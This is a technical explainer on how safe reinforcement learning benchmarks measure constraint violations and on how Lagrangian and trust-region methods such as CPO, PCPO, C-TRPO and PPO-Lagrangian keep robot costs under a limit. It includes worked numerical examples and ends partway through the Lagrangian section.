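# Constraint violations of Lagrangian and trust-region safe reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks

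## What counts as a constraint violation, and how the benchmarks measure it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its rule for picking actions is the policy. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, which training adjusts to increase the return, the sum of rewards over an episode. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and lasts 1,000 steps in most of the experiments below.

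An agent that learns by trial and error will try some harmful actions, which hardly matters in a simulator but could hurt someone if a robot is learning near people. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning therefore give the agent a second signal, the cost, which is usually 1 on a time step with an unsafe event and 0 otherwise. They look for the policy with the highest return that keeps the cost under a set limit. Two families of deep methods recur in the benchmarks. Lagrangian methods subtract the cost from the reward, with a weight that rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. Trust-region methods, of which constrained policy optimization (CPO) is the best known, compute a small policy change at each update that is predicted to respect the limit. How well either family keeps to the limit depends a good deal on how one counts violations.

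### The constrained Markov decision process

*Safety Gym* (OpenAI, 2019) illustrates constrained reinforcement learning with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine before training. If trips pay well enough, the car does best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it.

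Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives two reasons for setting a limit on unsafe behavior rather than a fixed penalty for it. First, nobody can work out in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent stays unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may not learn anything. Second, even if a penalty produces a safe policy by the end of training, it doesn't guarantee safety during training.

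The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions, each with its own threshold. Ray and colleagues fold every kind of unsafe event into a single cost, so their problem has one constraint:

maximise J_r(π) = E[ r_0 + r_1 + … + r_T ]

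subject to J_c(π) = E[ c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T ] ≤ d

Here π is the policy, r_t and c_t are the reward and the cost at step t, and E is the average over all the episodes that π could produce. J_c(π) is the episodic cost and d is the cost limit. A policy violates the constraint when J_c(π) exceeds d. Because E is an average, the constraint does not limit the cost of any single episode.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead defines both objectives with discounting, where an event t steps ahead counts γ^t as much as an immediate one, and uses γ = 0.99 in training. A robot that is unsafe on a steady 2.5% of steps has an undiscounted cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode but a discounted cost of about 2.5. The published tables use undiscounted sums. This can be seen from the paper's episodic costs above 900 for agents trained without a constraint, since a cost of 0 or 1 per step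 cannot add up to more than 100 when discounted at γ = 0.99.

### The benchmark suites

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019. In each environment, a simulated robot crosses a cluttered floor to do a task. Point moves in a plane, with one actuator for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. The tasks are Goal (reach a marked spot, then the next one), Button (press the highlighted button among several) and Push (shove a box to a marked spot). Each pairing of robot and task comes at three levels. Level 0 has nothing unsafe and tests whether an agent can learn the task at all, level 1 has some unsafe elements, and level 2 has many. That makes 18 environments with a constraint and 9 without. PointGoal1, for example, is the Point robot on the Goal task at level 1. The layout changes at random at the start of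 every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one route.

The robot incurs a cost when it comes into contact with certain things. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through but should not. Vases are fragile blocks that it should neither touch nor move, pillars are fixed obstacles, and gremlins are moving objects that it must avoid. In the Button task, pressing the wrong button also counts. In the benchmark environments, the cost on each step is 1 if any of these events happens and 0 otherwise, so a robot that hits a vase while standing in a hazard still incurs a cost of 1.

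The benchmarks count violations only against a hand-written list of unsafe events. By design, PointGoal1 contains a vase that the robot can hit without adding to its cost, and the level 1 Push environments contain a pillar that it can hit in the same way. A policy with zero cost in PointGoal1 may therefore still be hitting the vase. Ray and colleagues discuss a more general objection, that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost, where a designer can make the same mistakes. They answer that people can teach an agent its cost function from human judgements, as they can with a reward, and they conjecture that a rule such as not striking a human should carry over between tasks better than a reward does.

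Safety Gym depends on mujoco-py, a Python interface to the MuJoCo physics simulator that was not maintained after 2021. Partly for this reason, Ji and colleagues at Peking University rebuilt the suite directly on MuJoCo as Safety-Gymnasium. They kept the three original robots and tasks and added two robots, Racecar and the four-legged Ant. They also added new tasks, including Circle and Velocity. In Circle, the robot earns reward for following a circular track and incurs a cost for crossing a wall. In Velocity, standard simulated bodies such as HalfCheetah, Hopper and Humanoid earn reward for running and incur a cost for running too fast, with no obstacles to avoid. Ji and colleagues also retuned the Point and Car models to stop them from shaking, so PointGoal1 results from the two suites come from slightly different robots.

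SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, came with the environments. The team ran it on 54 environments: 40 single-agent navigation tasks, 6 single-agent velocity tasks, and 8 velocity tasks in which several agents jointly control one body.

OmniSafe, from the same group, is a collection of training algorithms that runs on Safety-Gymnasium. The *OmniSafe* preprint (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) lists the Lagrangian methods, CPO and its relatives, methods that learn a model of the environment, and methods that work from recorded data. In the published version, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) say they built it because OpenAI had never updated the four baseline algorithms it released with Safety Gym, and the software framework those algorithms relied on had been obsolete for years.

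Gronauer's *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (2022) is a smaller suite that uses the free PyBullet simulator. It has four agents (a ball, a car, a drone and an ant) and four tasks, including gathering apples while avoiding bombs and running between two boundaries under a speed limit.

OpenAI has archived Safety Gym and expects no further updates, according to a copy of the project's front page in the *Safety Gym* entry on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Gronauer has also archived his suite, Bullet-Safety-Gym, and refers users to Safety-Gymnasium, among others. New work mostly uses Safety-Gymnasium, SafePO and OmniSafe, which the Peking University group PKU-Alignment features among its main projects. Bullet-Safety-Gym is still used, though. Liu, Guo and colleagues' *DSRL*, a set of recorded data for training safe agents offline, installs it with Safety-Gymnasium by default.

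### What a limit of 25 permits

Safety Gym supplies the cost signal and leaves the limit to whoever runs the experiment. Ray and colleagues set d = 25 for every constrained method in every environment, and Ji and colleagues kept the number. With 1,000 steps per episode and a cost of 0 or 1 per step, it allows

25 / 1,000 = 0.025,

or unsafe behaviour on 2.5% of all steps. Over 100 episodes a fully compliant robot may spend 2,500 steps doing things that the designer marked as unsafe. These could be 25 separate knocks per episode, or one slow drive through a hazard circle that takes 25 steps, since the cost accrues for as long as the robot stays inside. A compliant policy is therefore not an accident-free one. The stricter standard of at most one unsafe step per episode needs its own evidence.

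The difficulty of meeting the limit varies with the task. Ji and colleagues found that plain proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that ignores cost, ends with an episodic cost of 48 on PointGoal1 and 399 on CarButton1. To meet a limit of 25, an agent must take roughly half as many unsafe steps as plain PPO on PointGoal1 and 94% fewer on CarButton1.

Ray and colleagues defend limits by arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which reducing the quantity further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. This is plausible for a chemical concentration or a motor temperature, but less so for a robot that breaks vases, where the 25th breakage is about as bad as the first. The limit makes more sense as a test of whether a method can hold a quantity at a preset level. A method can pass that test and still produce a robot that is too unsafe to use.

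### Four ways to put a number on it

The simplest measure is the **final episodic cost**, which estimates J_c for the finished policy by averaging over N episodes:

J_c ≈ (C_1 + C_2 + … + C_N) / N

C_i is the total cost of episode i, and N, the number of episodes, is often small. Ray and colleagues collected 30 episodes (30,000 steps) between updates for Point and Car, and 60 episodes for Doggo. Ji and colleagues base their tables on 10 evaluation iterations spread over several training runs with different random seeds.

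To average across tasks with very different costs, Ray and colleagues define a **normalised violation**:

M_c = max(0, J_c − d) / max(ε, J_c,PPO − d), with ε = 10⁻⁶

J_c,PPO is the final episodic cost of plain PPO in the same environment, and ε only keeps the denominator above zero. A value of 0 means the policy complies with the constraint, and a value of 1 means it exceeds the limit by as much as an agent that ignores safety. The maximum in the numerator prevents a very cautious policy in one task from offsetting a violation in another when results are averaged over environments.

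The Safety-Gymnasium tables use a measure with a similar name to Safety Gym's but a different formula. Their normalised cost is J_c / d, so 1.00 is the limit and anything below it complies. On PointGoal1, Ji and colleagues report a cost of 37.62 for PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with a cost penalty whose weight adjusts during training. With a limit of 25, that is 1.50 on their scale. Safety Gym's scale divides the excess over the limit by plain PPO's excess, which gives 12.62 / 23.20, or 0.54, using their PPO cost of 48.20. On CarButton1, the same 37.62 would still be 1.50 on the first scale but only 0.03 on the second, because plain PPO's cost is much higher there. A small average violation on Safety Gym's scale can therefore correspond to a cost 50% over the limit.

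Both of these describe the policy at the end. For harm done while learning, Ray and colleagues propose the **cost rate**:

ρ_c = (sum of all costs in training) / (number of training steps)

If T is the episode length, the average cost per training episode is within the limit d exactly when ρ_c × T ≤ d. For d = 25 and T = 1,000, this means ρ_c ≤ 0.025.

The alternative is **cost regret**, which counts only the excess:

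R = Σ max(0, J_c(π_k) − d), summed over the training episodes k

where π_k is the policy in use during episode k. The vocabulary is unsettled, and Ray and colleagues call the cost rate itself a measure of regret. Here "cost regret" always means the sum of the excesses.

Before 2019, some researchers compared methods by looking at learning curves and preferring the ones with fewer or smaller spikes. Others counted how often the agent entered a forbidden state during training. Ray and colleagues favor counting, and they include everything the agent actually did rather than using separate test episodes. They prefer the cost rate to measures that count only the excess over the limit, mainly because equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk, whether above or below the limit. A collision is still harmful in an episode that stays within the limit. The cost rate also allows some comparison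 between runs of different length, which total cost does not, and it is easy to check against the limit.

They concede that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a run whose cost is constant, even though the swinging run is clearly worse. They also note that averaging over a long run can hide a bad beginning.

### Two runs with the same cost rate

Suppose the cost limit is 25 per episode. One training run holds its episodic cost at exactly 25 throughout, while another alternates from update to update between policies that cost 0 and 50. Both average 25 per episode, a cost rate of 0.025, so both meet the limit on average. But the second run violates the limit half the time, and its excess over the limit, averaged over all episodes, is 12.5. The table adds two more runs. Each run lasts 10,000 episodes, or 10 million steps, which is how long Ray and colleagues trained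 Point and Car.

| Episodic cost during training | Cost rate | Share of episodes in violation | Cost regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 25 | 0.025 | 0% | 0 |
| Alternating between 0 and 50 | 0.025 | 50% | 125,000 |
| Steady at 5 | 0.005 | 0% | 0 |
| 100 for the first 1,000 episodes, then 20 | 0.028 | 10% | 75,000 |

Cost regret distinguishes the first two runs, but cost rate does not. Cost rate does distinguish the steady runs, since the run at 25 has five times as many unsafe steps as the run at 5, but both have zero regret. The alternating run has a lower cost rate than the run with the bad start, but higher regret. A paper that reports only one of these metrics can therefore miss failures that the other would show.

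The last row also shows how longer training dilutes early violations in the cost rate. Ray and colleagues trained Doggo for 100 million steps, ten times as long as this run. If the run with the bad start were extended to that length, still at a cost of 20 per episode, its cost rate would fall from 0.028, which misses the target, to 0.0208, which meets it. The early violations and the regret of 75,000 would not change.

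Swings also make the final episodic cost unreliable, because it depends on when training stops. The alternating run ends at 0 or at 50. Averaging over the last five updates narrows the gap, giving 20 or 30 depending on whether the last update gives 0 or 50, but the same run can still satisfy or violate the constraint by chance. This matters under Ray and colleagues' ranking rule, which places any agent that violates the constraint below every agent that satisfies it, whatever their returns.

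### An average that hides the bad episodes

Average cost can also hide rare, severe failures in a single finished policy. Suppose a policy takes no unsafe steps in 90% of episodes and 250 in the other 10%. Its average episodic cost is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 250 = 25, which meets a limit of 25. A policy with a cost of exactly 25 in every episode also meets it. Most people would treat the two policies very differently, since the first goes badly wrong in one episode out of ten.

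Ray and colleagues mention several other CMDP constraints that can distinguish the two policies. A chance constraint caps the probability that an episode's cost reaches some level. The erratic policy goes above 25 in 10% of episodes and the steady one never does. A constraint on conditional value at risk caps the average cost of the worst episodes. Over the worst tenth, that average is 250 for the erratic policy and 25 for the steady one. A constraint can also limit the expected cost separately in every state. The benchmark problem set by Ray and colleagues constrains only the average cost.

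The erratic policy is also hard to measure. In a ten-episode test, there is about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of no bad episodes, which gives a measured cost of 0. There is a 39% chance of exactly one, which gives a cost of 25, equal to the limit, and a 26% chance of two or more, which gives a cost of at least 50. Testing for thirty episodes reduces the chance of measuring a cost of 0 to about 4%, but the standard error of the average is still nearly 14, more than half the limit.

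## How constrained policy optimization and related trust-region methods handle the limit

CPO also has to estimate the episodic cost from a limited number of episodes, and it uses the same episodes to predict how a policy change will affect that cost. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented CPO as the first general-purpose policy search method for constrained reinforcement learning to guarantee near-compliance at every update, even when the policy is a neural network.

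### Predicting the cost of a policy that has never run

Each CPO update aims to choose the policy with the highest return among those that are close to the current policy, π_k, and satisfy J_C(π) ≤ d. Measuring J_C(π) directly would mean running every candidate and taking many of the unsafe steps that the limit is there to prevent, so CPO estimates J_C(π) from data that π_k has already produced.

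The estimate relies on advantages. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the extra discounted cost to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π_k, compared with following π_k all along. A value of 0.5 means half an unsafe step more than usual. The reward advantage A(s, a) is the same thing for reward. An exact identity connects advantages to the cost of a new policy:

J_C(π) − J_C(π_k) = E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

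Here the actions come from π and the states are those that π would visit. Since the agent has only visited the states that π_k leads to, CPO averages over those states instead. The substitution is accurate for very small policy changes and gets worse as the two policies drift apart. CPO therefore caps the average KL divergence between them, a measure of how differently they would act, at a small number δ. The policies within this cap form the trust region. The update becomes:

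maximise E[A(s, a)]

subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ

### One update, step by step

A policy network has thousands of parameters, so CPO solves a simplified version of this problem. If x is the change in the parameters, one update goes as follows.

1. The agent runs π_k for a batch of episodes. CPO computes the current excess c = J_C(π_k) − d, which is negative when the policy complies, and estimates both kinds of advantage with the help of two networks that predict future reward and future cost.
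2. CPO linearises the reward and the cost. With g as the gradient of the reward objective and b as the gradient of the cost, the predicted change in the objective is gᵀx and the predicted excess is c + bᵀx.
3. It approximates the KL divergence by the quadratic ½xᵀHx, where H is the Fisher information matrix. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so inverting it would take too long. CPO instead approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative procedure.
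4. It maximises gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ. The dual of this problem has only two unknowns: a price η on moving the policy and a weight λ on the cost. The solution is x = (1/η) H⁻¹(g − λb), and with a single constraint an exact formula gives both unknowns.
5. A line search shrinks the step until the sampled estimates of cost and KL divergence, without the linear and quadratic shortcuts, meet their bounds.
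6. If no step inside the trust region brings the predicted cost down to the limit, CPO drops the reward and takes a recovery step, x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) H⁻¹b. This is the step that reduces the predicted cost most. A line search follows here too.

CPO and Lagrangian methods both move the policy along g − λb, but CPO computes the weight λ from scratch at every update instead of adjusting the previous value.

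In a made-up example, a policy has two parameters, H is the identity matrix, and δ = 0.01, so one update can move the parameters a distance of at most √0.02 ≈ 0.141. Raising either parameter by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the reward objective, and raising the first by 0.1 also adds 2 to the cost. The cost limit is 25.

If the current cost is 20, no step inside the trust region can raise the predicted cost above 22.8, so the limit of 25 doesn't affect the update. λ is 0, and CPO raises both parameters by 0.1 for a predicted cost of 22. If the cost is 24, that same step would give 26, so CPO sets λ to about 0.03 and moves by (0.05, 0.132), which brings the predicted cost to 25. At a cost of 27, λ rises to 0.1, and the update returns the predicted cost to 25 with no reward improvement. At 29, no step inside the trust region can reach the limit, and the recovery step lowers the predicted cost to 26.2.

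When the limit constrains an update, CPO chooses a policy whose predicted cost equals the limit, with no margin. If the prediction errors are as likely to be positive as negative, about half of the updates near the limit will violate it.

### What the guarantee allows

Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far one update can overshoot:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

ε_C = max over states s of | E[A_C(s, a)] |, with the action a drawn from the new policy

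ε_C is the size of the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, from switching to the new policy for a single action. It is zero if the policy does not change.

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the slack is 0.141 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400 × ε_C. Since the discounted cost cannot exceed 100 at this γ, the bound is uninformative once ε_C passes about 0.07, or about 0.05 if the limit is 25 on the discounted scale. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which raises the slack to about 5,600 × ε_C and the largest possible discounted cost to 200. The bound then becomes uninformative once ε_C passes about 0.036.

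An ε_C of 0.07 is small. A single state anywhere in the environment is enough to produce it, if the new policy's next action there adds a 7% chance of one more unsafe step. A robot beside a hazard circle can easily be in such a state, because turning the wrong way may lead to several unsafe steps. The trust region allows this because it limits the average change in the policy, which can still change a lot in rarely visited states.

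The bound also applies only to an exact solution of the update problem that uses true averages instead of sampled ones. It does not cover recovery steps or errors from linearising and small batches.

Achiam and colleagues derive an update that would keep every policy within the limit if the starting policy complies. It adds a penalty for policy change to the predicted cost, but they found the penalty so steep for γ close to 1 that the steps might be very small. Under the bound, holding the slack to 1 when ε_C is 0.07 would require a δ of about one millionth, ten thousand times smaller than the value they used. They chose the larger steps and gave up the strict guarantee.

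Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) compensates for its approximation errors with a safety factor called cost shaping. A small network learns to predict the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps, and CPO adds that probability to the cost. The limit applies to this higher cost, which leaves a margin between the true cost and the limit.

### The 2017 experiments

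Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks. In Circle, the robot earns reward for running around a wide circle and incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. They ran a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid on Circle, but only the point mass and the ant on Gather. The last column of the table assumes that episodes run to full length.

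| Environment | Steps per episode | Cost limit | Steps per update | Episodes per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50–65 | 5 | 50,000 | about 770–1,000 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 10 | 100,000 | 200 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 10 | 50,000 | 50 |
| Point-Gather | 15 | 0.1 | 50,000 | about 3,300 |
| Ant-Gather | 500 | 0.2 | 100,000 | 200 |

"Constrained Policy Optimization" mainly compares CPO with a Lagrangian method it calls primal-dual optimization. This method uses the same trust-region step as CPO but updates the Lagrange multiplier λ gradually, adding 0.01 times the latest excess over the limit. The experiments used 5 seeds for the point mass and 10 for the other robots.

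Constrained policy optimization (CPO) kept the cost close to the limit in all five environments, and almost exactly at the limit in the two Point environments. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training, but not throughout. In Ant-Circle, its cost stayed near the limit until the ant learned to run, at about iteration 350, and then spiked because the multiplier λ could not rise fast enough. Starting λ at 1,000 kept the point mass within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward. Fixed penalties did worse in Ant-Circle, where the ant ignored the cost with a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

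Achiam and colleagues used cost shaping in every experiment except Point-Gather, so all the other learning curves show the inflated cost. In a separate comparison of true costs, CPO without shaping came close to meeting the limit, and shaping removed almost all of the remaining overshoot.

CPO can also need tuning. It spares the user from choosing a learning rate for λ, as Achiam and colleagues argue, but for the ant and the humanoid it needed a suitable value for the setting that controls how far ahead the cost advantage estimates look. When that setting was at its maximum of 1, CPO greatly overestimated the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues chose 0.5 after searching over three values, though 0.92 worked nearly as well.

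### Why CPO overshot on Safety Gym

Two years later, Achiam co-led the Safety Gym benchmark, where CPO missed the limit in nearly every environment and the Lagrangian methods mostly met it. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts the 2017 result. They infer that approximation errors kept CPO from satisfying the constraints, and that the Safety Gym environments are harder than those where researchers had tried CPO before. Ji and colleagues blame CPO's linear and quadratic Taylor approximations and the inversion of the large Fisher matrix, which can occasionally produce bad updates.

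Approximation error cannot fully explain CPO's constraint violations, because the Lagrangian methods have it too. TRPO-Lagrangian combines a learned λ with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the method for unconstrained problems that CPO extends. It uses the same quadratic approximation and conjugate gradient shortcut as CPO, but it complied with the constraints far better on Safety Gym. Ray and colleagues say that Lagrangian methods enforce the constraints "despite approximation errors".

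CPO and Lagrangian methods respond differently to a recurring error. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the cost after every update is 3 higher than CPO predicted. Starting from 28, CPO plans for 25 and ends up at 28 again, then repeats this at the next update because it keeps no record of earlier misses. In a Lagrangian method, λ keeps rising while the cost is above 25, which eventually corrects the error. This memory of past violations was a drawback in the 2017 experiments, when λ lagged behind an ant that had suddenly learned to run. It may have helped in Safety Gym, but that is an inference from how the methods work, and Ray and colleagues did not test it.

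Their setup also differed from the 2017 one in several ways that could have hurt CPO:

- They left out the network that predicts failures, and with it the cost shaping that had removed most of the overshoot in 2017.
- Each update used 30 episodes for Point and Car, against at least 50 and up to about 3,300 in 2017. If the cost of single episodes has a standard deviation of 30, an average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 5.5. With 1,000 episodes it is about 1.
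- The random layouts add to the noise.

Cost shaping probably isn't the main factor, since CPO came close to the limit without it in 2017. On Safety Gym, CPO's average excess over the limit was 59% of plain PPO's. Ray and colleagues didn't run CPO there with the failure predictor or with much larger batches, either of which would help separate these causes.

*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) offers another explanation, that CPO oscillates around the limit because its estimates of the cost advantage are noisy and because the constraint enters the problem only when the policy is already close to the limit. The second cause is present in the two-parameter example, where CPO at a cost of 20 behaves as if there were no limit. It explains well how a policy can reach the limit too fast and cross it.

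The explanation is less convincing for a policy that stays far above the limit, because CPO should then be taking repeated recovery steps that ignore reward. If the cost still doesn't fall, those steps are failing, perhaps because of poor cost-gradient estimates or a fault in the particular implementation. The noise part of the explanation therefore fits the Safety Gym results better than the late-constraint part.

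In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) says that Safety Gym revealed "the limits of CPO" and inspired a change of direction. His next method was a modified Lagrangian one. Other researchers kept the trust region and changed the update.

### Projecting back: PCPO

Projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO) first takes the reward step that TRPO would take, ignoring the cost. It then projects the result onto the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit, measuring distance by either KL divergence or the L² distance between parameters.

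PCPO is designed to remove CPO's infeasible case. CPO needs a recovery step whenever the limit lies outside the trust region, while PCPO can always project because the trust region doesn't restrict the projection. In the two-parameter example at a cost of 29, PCPO moves by (−0.2, 0.1) and reaches a predicted cost of 25, compared with 26.2 for CPO. But PCPO's step has a length of 0.224, beyond the 0.141 that the trust region allows, and the linear cost prediction is less accurate at that distance. At a cost of 24, PCPO gains less reward than CPO for the same predicted cost, because it chooses the reward step before it considers the constraint.

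*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that its method matched or beat the leading alternatives on both reward and constraint satisfaction in every case, and that some tasks may favour one kind of projection over the other. Milosevic and colleagues judge that the projection improves stability but further limits reward.

### Avoiding the matrix: FOCOPS and CUP

FOCOPS, short for first order constrained optimization in policy space, removes the Taylor approximations and the Fisher matrix. It starts from the exact solution of the trust-region problem when the policy can be any probability distribution at all, without the restrictions of a neural network:

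π*(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) · exp[ (A(s, a) − λA_C(s, a)) / η ]

Actions with a good balance of reward and cost become more likely, and others less likely. FOCOPS then trains the policy network to approximate the resulting policy π*, using ordinary gradient steps. Ji and colleagues describe this as solving the constrained problem directly and projecting the solution onto the policies the network can represent.

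CUP (constrained update projection) keeps PCPO's two stages, a reward step and then a projection, but carries out both with a first-order optimizer. According to Ji and colleagues, this avoids approximating the objective with a convex function.

FOCOPS and CUP avoid the Taylor approximations that Ji and colleagues see as the problem in CPO, but they also change how λ is set. They adjust it gradually from the measured cost, as a Lagrangian method does, whereas CPO solves for it anew at each update. Milosevic and colleagues therefore group the two with TRPO-Lagrangian as methods that rely on Lagrangian-inspired routines. If FOCOPS meets the cost limit where CPO doesn't, the cause could be the simpler optimisation or the λ that carries over between updates, so the comparison can't show that the Taylor approximations caused CPO's violations.

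### Reshaping the trust region: C-TRPO

Constrained trust region policy optimization (C-TRPO), the method of Milosevic and colleagues, builds the limit into the trust region itself. It replaces the KL divergence with

KL + β · D_φ

where D_φ is a barrier term that grows without bound as the new policy's cost approaches the limit. The parameter β sets how strongly the barrier counts. If C-TRPO could compute this divergence exactly, every policy in the trust region would comply, and a run that began with a compliant policy would never violate the limit. In practice it has to estimate the cost from samples, so violations still happen.

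The effect is clearest in the quadratic approximation, where the matrix H becomes

H + β · φ''(m) · bbᵀ

Here b is again the cost gradient and m is the margin, the distance between the current cost and the limit. Milosevic and colleagues use φ(x) = x log x, for which φ''(m) = 1/m. As the margin shrinks, any move that changes the cost uses up more of the trust region, so the updates turn parallel to the limit. The method approaches CPO when β is close to 0, and an update cannot raise the cost when β is very large.

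C-TRPO also changes the recovery rule. After a violation, it minimises only the cost until the cost falls below a set fraction of the limit, then optimises the reward again. The experiments used 80%, so with a limit of 25 the cost must fall below 20. Without this rule, a run that starts out unsafe can get stuck at the limit.

The table applies three of the methods to the two-parameter example with β = 1. It scales the costs in the barrier term by 1 − γ = 0.01, following the definition by Milosevic and colleagues. Each cell gives the predicted cost after one update and, in brackets, the predicted change in the reward objective. For C-TRPO, the rows at 20 and 24 assume that the previous policy complied with the limit.

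| Cost now | CPO | PCPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22.0 (+0.20) | 22.0 (+0.20) | 21.3 (+0.18) |
| 24 | 25.0 (+0.18) | 25.0 (+0.15) | 24.5 (+0.15) |
| 27 | 25.0 (0.00) | 25.0 (0.00) | 24.2 (−0.14) |
| 29 | 26.2 (−0.14) | 25.0 (−0.10) | 26.2 (−0.14) |

C-TRPO slows down before it reaches the limit, and at 24 it still has some margin after the update. A prediction error of 0.3 at that point would make CPO and PCPO exceed the limit, but not C-TRPO.

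Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks (four navigation and four locomotion), with 5 seeds and 10 million steps per run. C-TRPO's return was competitive with the leading methods. On average over the tasks, its final policies met the cost limit while those of CPO and CUP did not, and it accumulated less cost regret than the other high-return methods. Milosevic and colleagues attribute the improvement over CPO to slower and less frequent oscillations around the limit.

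The C-TRPO paper also tests the reshaped trust region and the 80% recovery rule separately, and finds that each reduces violations. This gives some support to its explanation that CPO responds to the limit too late. But the recovery rule is partly a safety margin, since it pushes the cost well below the limit after every violation, and a margin helps whatever the cause of the overshoot. The paper also reports that C-TRPO's performance depends closely on accurate estimates of the cost advantage, so the method remains exposed to the same noise as CPO. Raising β above 1 to make it more cautious starts to reduce the return, which the paper attributes partly to noise in the barrier term.

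## How Lagrangian methods work, and why the cost swings around the limit

A Lagrangian method puts a weight on the cost, the Lagrange multiplier λ, which works like the fine in the self-driving car example. Unlike CPO, it carries this weight over from one update to the next. The method is simple to implement, but carrying λ over makes the cost swing around the limit.

### From a limit to a fine

The Lagrangian combines the return and the limit in one function:

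L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose the policy is fixed and λ is free to make L as small as possible. If the policy complies, J_C(π) − d is zero or negative, so L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. If the policy violates the limit, raising λ lowers L without end. The problem

max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) ]

therefore has the same solution as the constrained problem, since every violating policy scores minus infinity. Ray and colleagues write their Lagrangian methods in this form. They solve it with gradient steps that raise L in the policy's parameters and lower it in λ.

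Swapping the max and the min makes the problem easier because, for a fixed λ, finding the best policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc on each step. The remaining term, λd, is the same for every policy. The swap is valid only if both orders give the same value. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the condition for this, which is that some policy must have a cost strictly below the limit d. The result covers all possible policies, including random ones. A neural network can represent only some of these, so in deep reinforcement learning the two orders may give slightly different values.

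Here is a made-up example. A robot can take a short route through hazards, for a return of 60 and a cost of 50, or a long route, for a return of 10 and a cost of 0. Its policy takes the short route with probability p, so the return is 10 + 50p and the cost is 50p. With a limit of 25, the best compliant policy has p = 0.5 and a return of 35. The Lagrangian is

L = 10 + 25λ + 50p(1 − λ)

If λ is below 1, the best p is 1, and L is 60 − 25λ. If λ is above 1, the best p is 0, and L is 10 + 25λ. These values are lowest at λ = 1, where L is 35, the same as the best reward in the constrained problem.

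At λ = 1, though, every p gives L = 35. A designer who knew the right fine and fixed λ there could still end up with a robot that always takes the short route, at twice the cost limit. Ding and colleagues call this mistake the scalarization fallacy. No fixed λ singles out p = 0.5 here. A fine slightly below 1 leads to a cost of 50, and one slightly above 1 leads to a cost of 0.

### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

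PPO collects a batch of episodes, estimates the advantage of each action, and then makes several passes over the batch to make good actions more likely. It limits how far one batch can change the policy by clipping its objective. Once the probability of an action has changed by more than a set fraction, changing it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. PPO-Lagrangian adds a λ update and a second kind of advantage:

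1. The agent runs the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. The program averages the total cost per episode to get an estimate Ĵ_C.
3. It updates the fine: λ ← max(0, λ + K_I (Ĵ_C − d)). K_I is the learning rate of λ.
4. The program uses two networks like CPO's, called critics, to estimate the reward advantage A and the cost advantage A_C of each action.
5. It combines them into a single advantage, (A − λA_C) / (1 + λ).
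6. PPO updates the policy with the combined advantage.
7. The critics train on the new batch, and the loop starts again.

Suppose λ is 0.5, K_I is 0.01 and the batch has an average cost of 40 against a limit of 25. The excess of 15 raises λ to 0.65. Under the old λ, an action with a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2 had a combined advantage of (1 − 0.5 × 2) / 1.5 = 0, so PPO would have left its probability unchanged. Under the new λ, its combined advantage is (1 − 0.65 × 2) / 1.65, or about −0.18, so PPO makes the action less likely.

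Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the size of the update steady. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) introduces this step because a large λ can otherwise cause policy changes large enough to destabilise learning. The division makes the weights on reward and cost always add up to 1. They are 0.5 each at λ = 1, and 0.1 on reward and 0.9 on cost at λ = 9.

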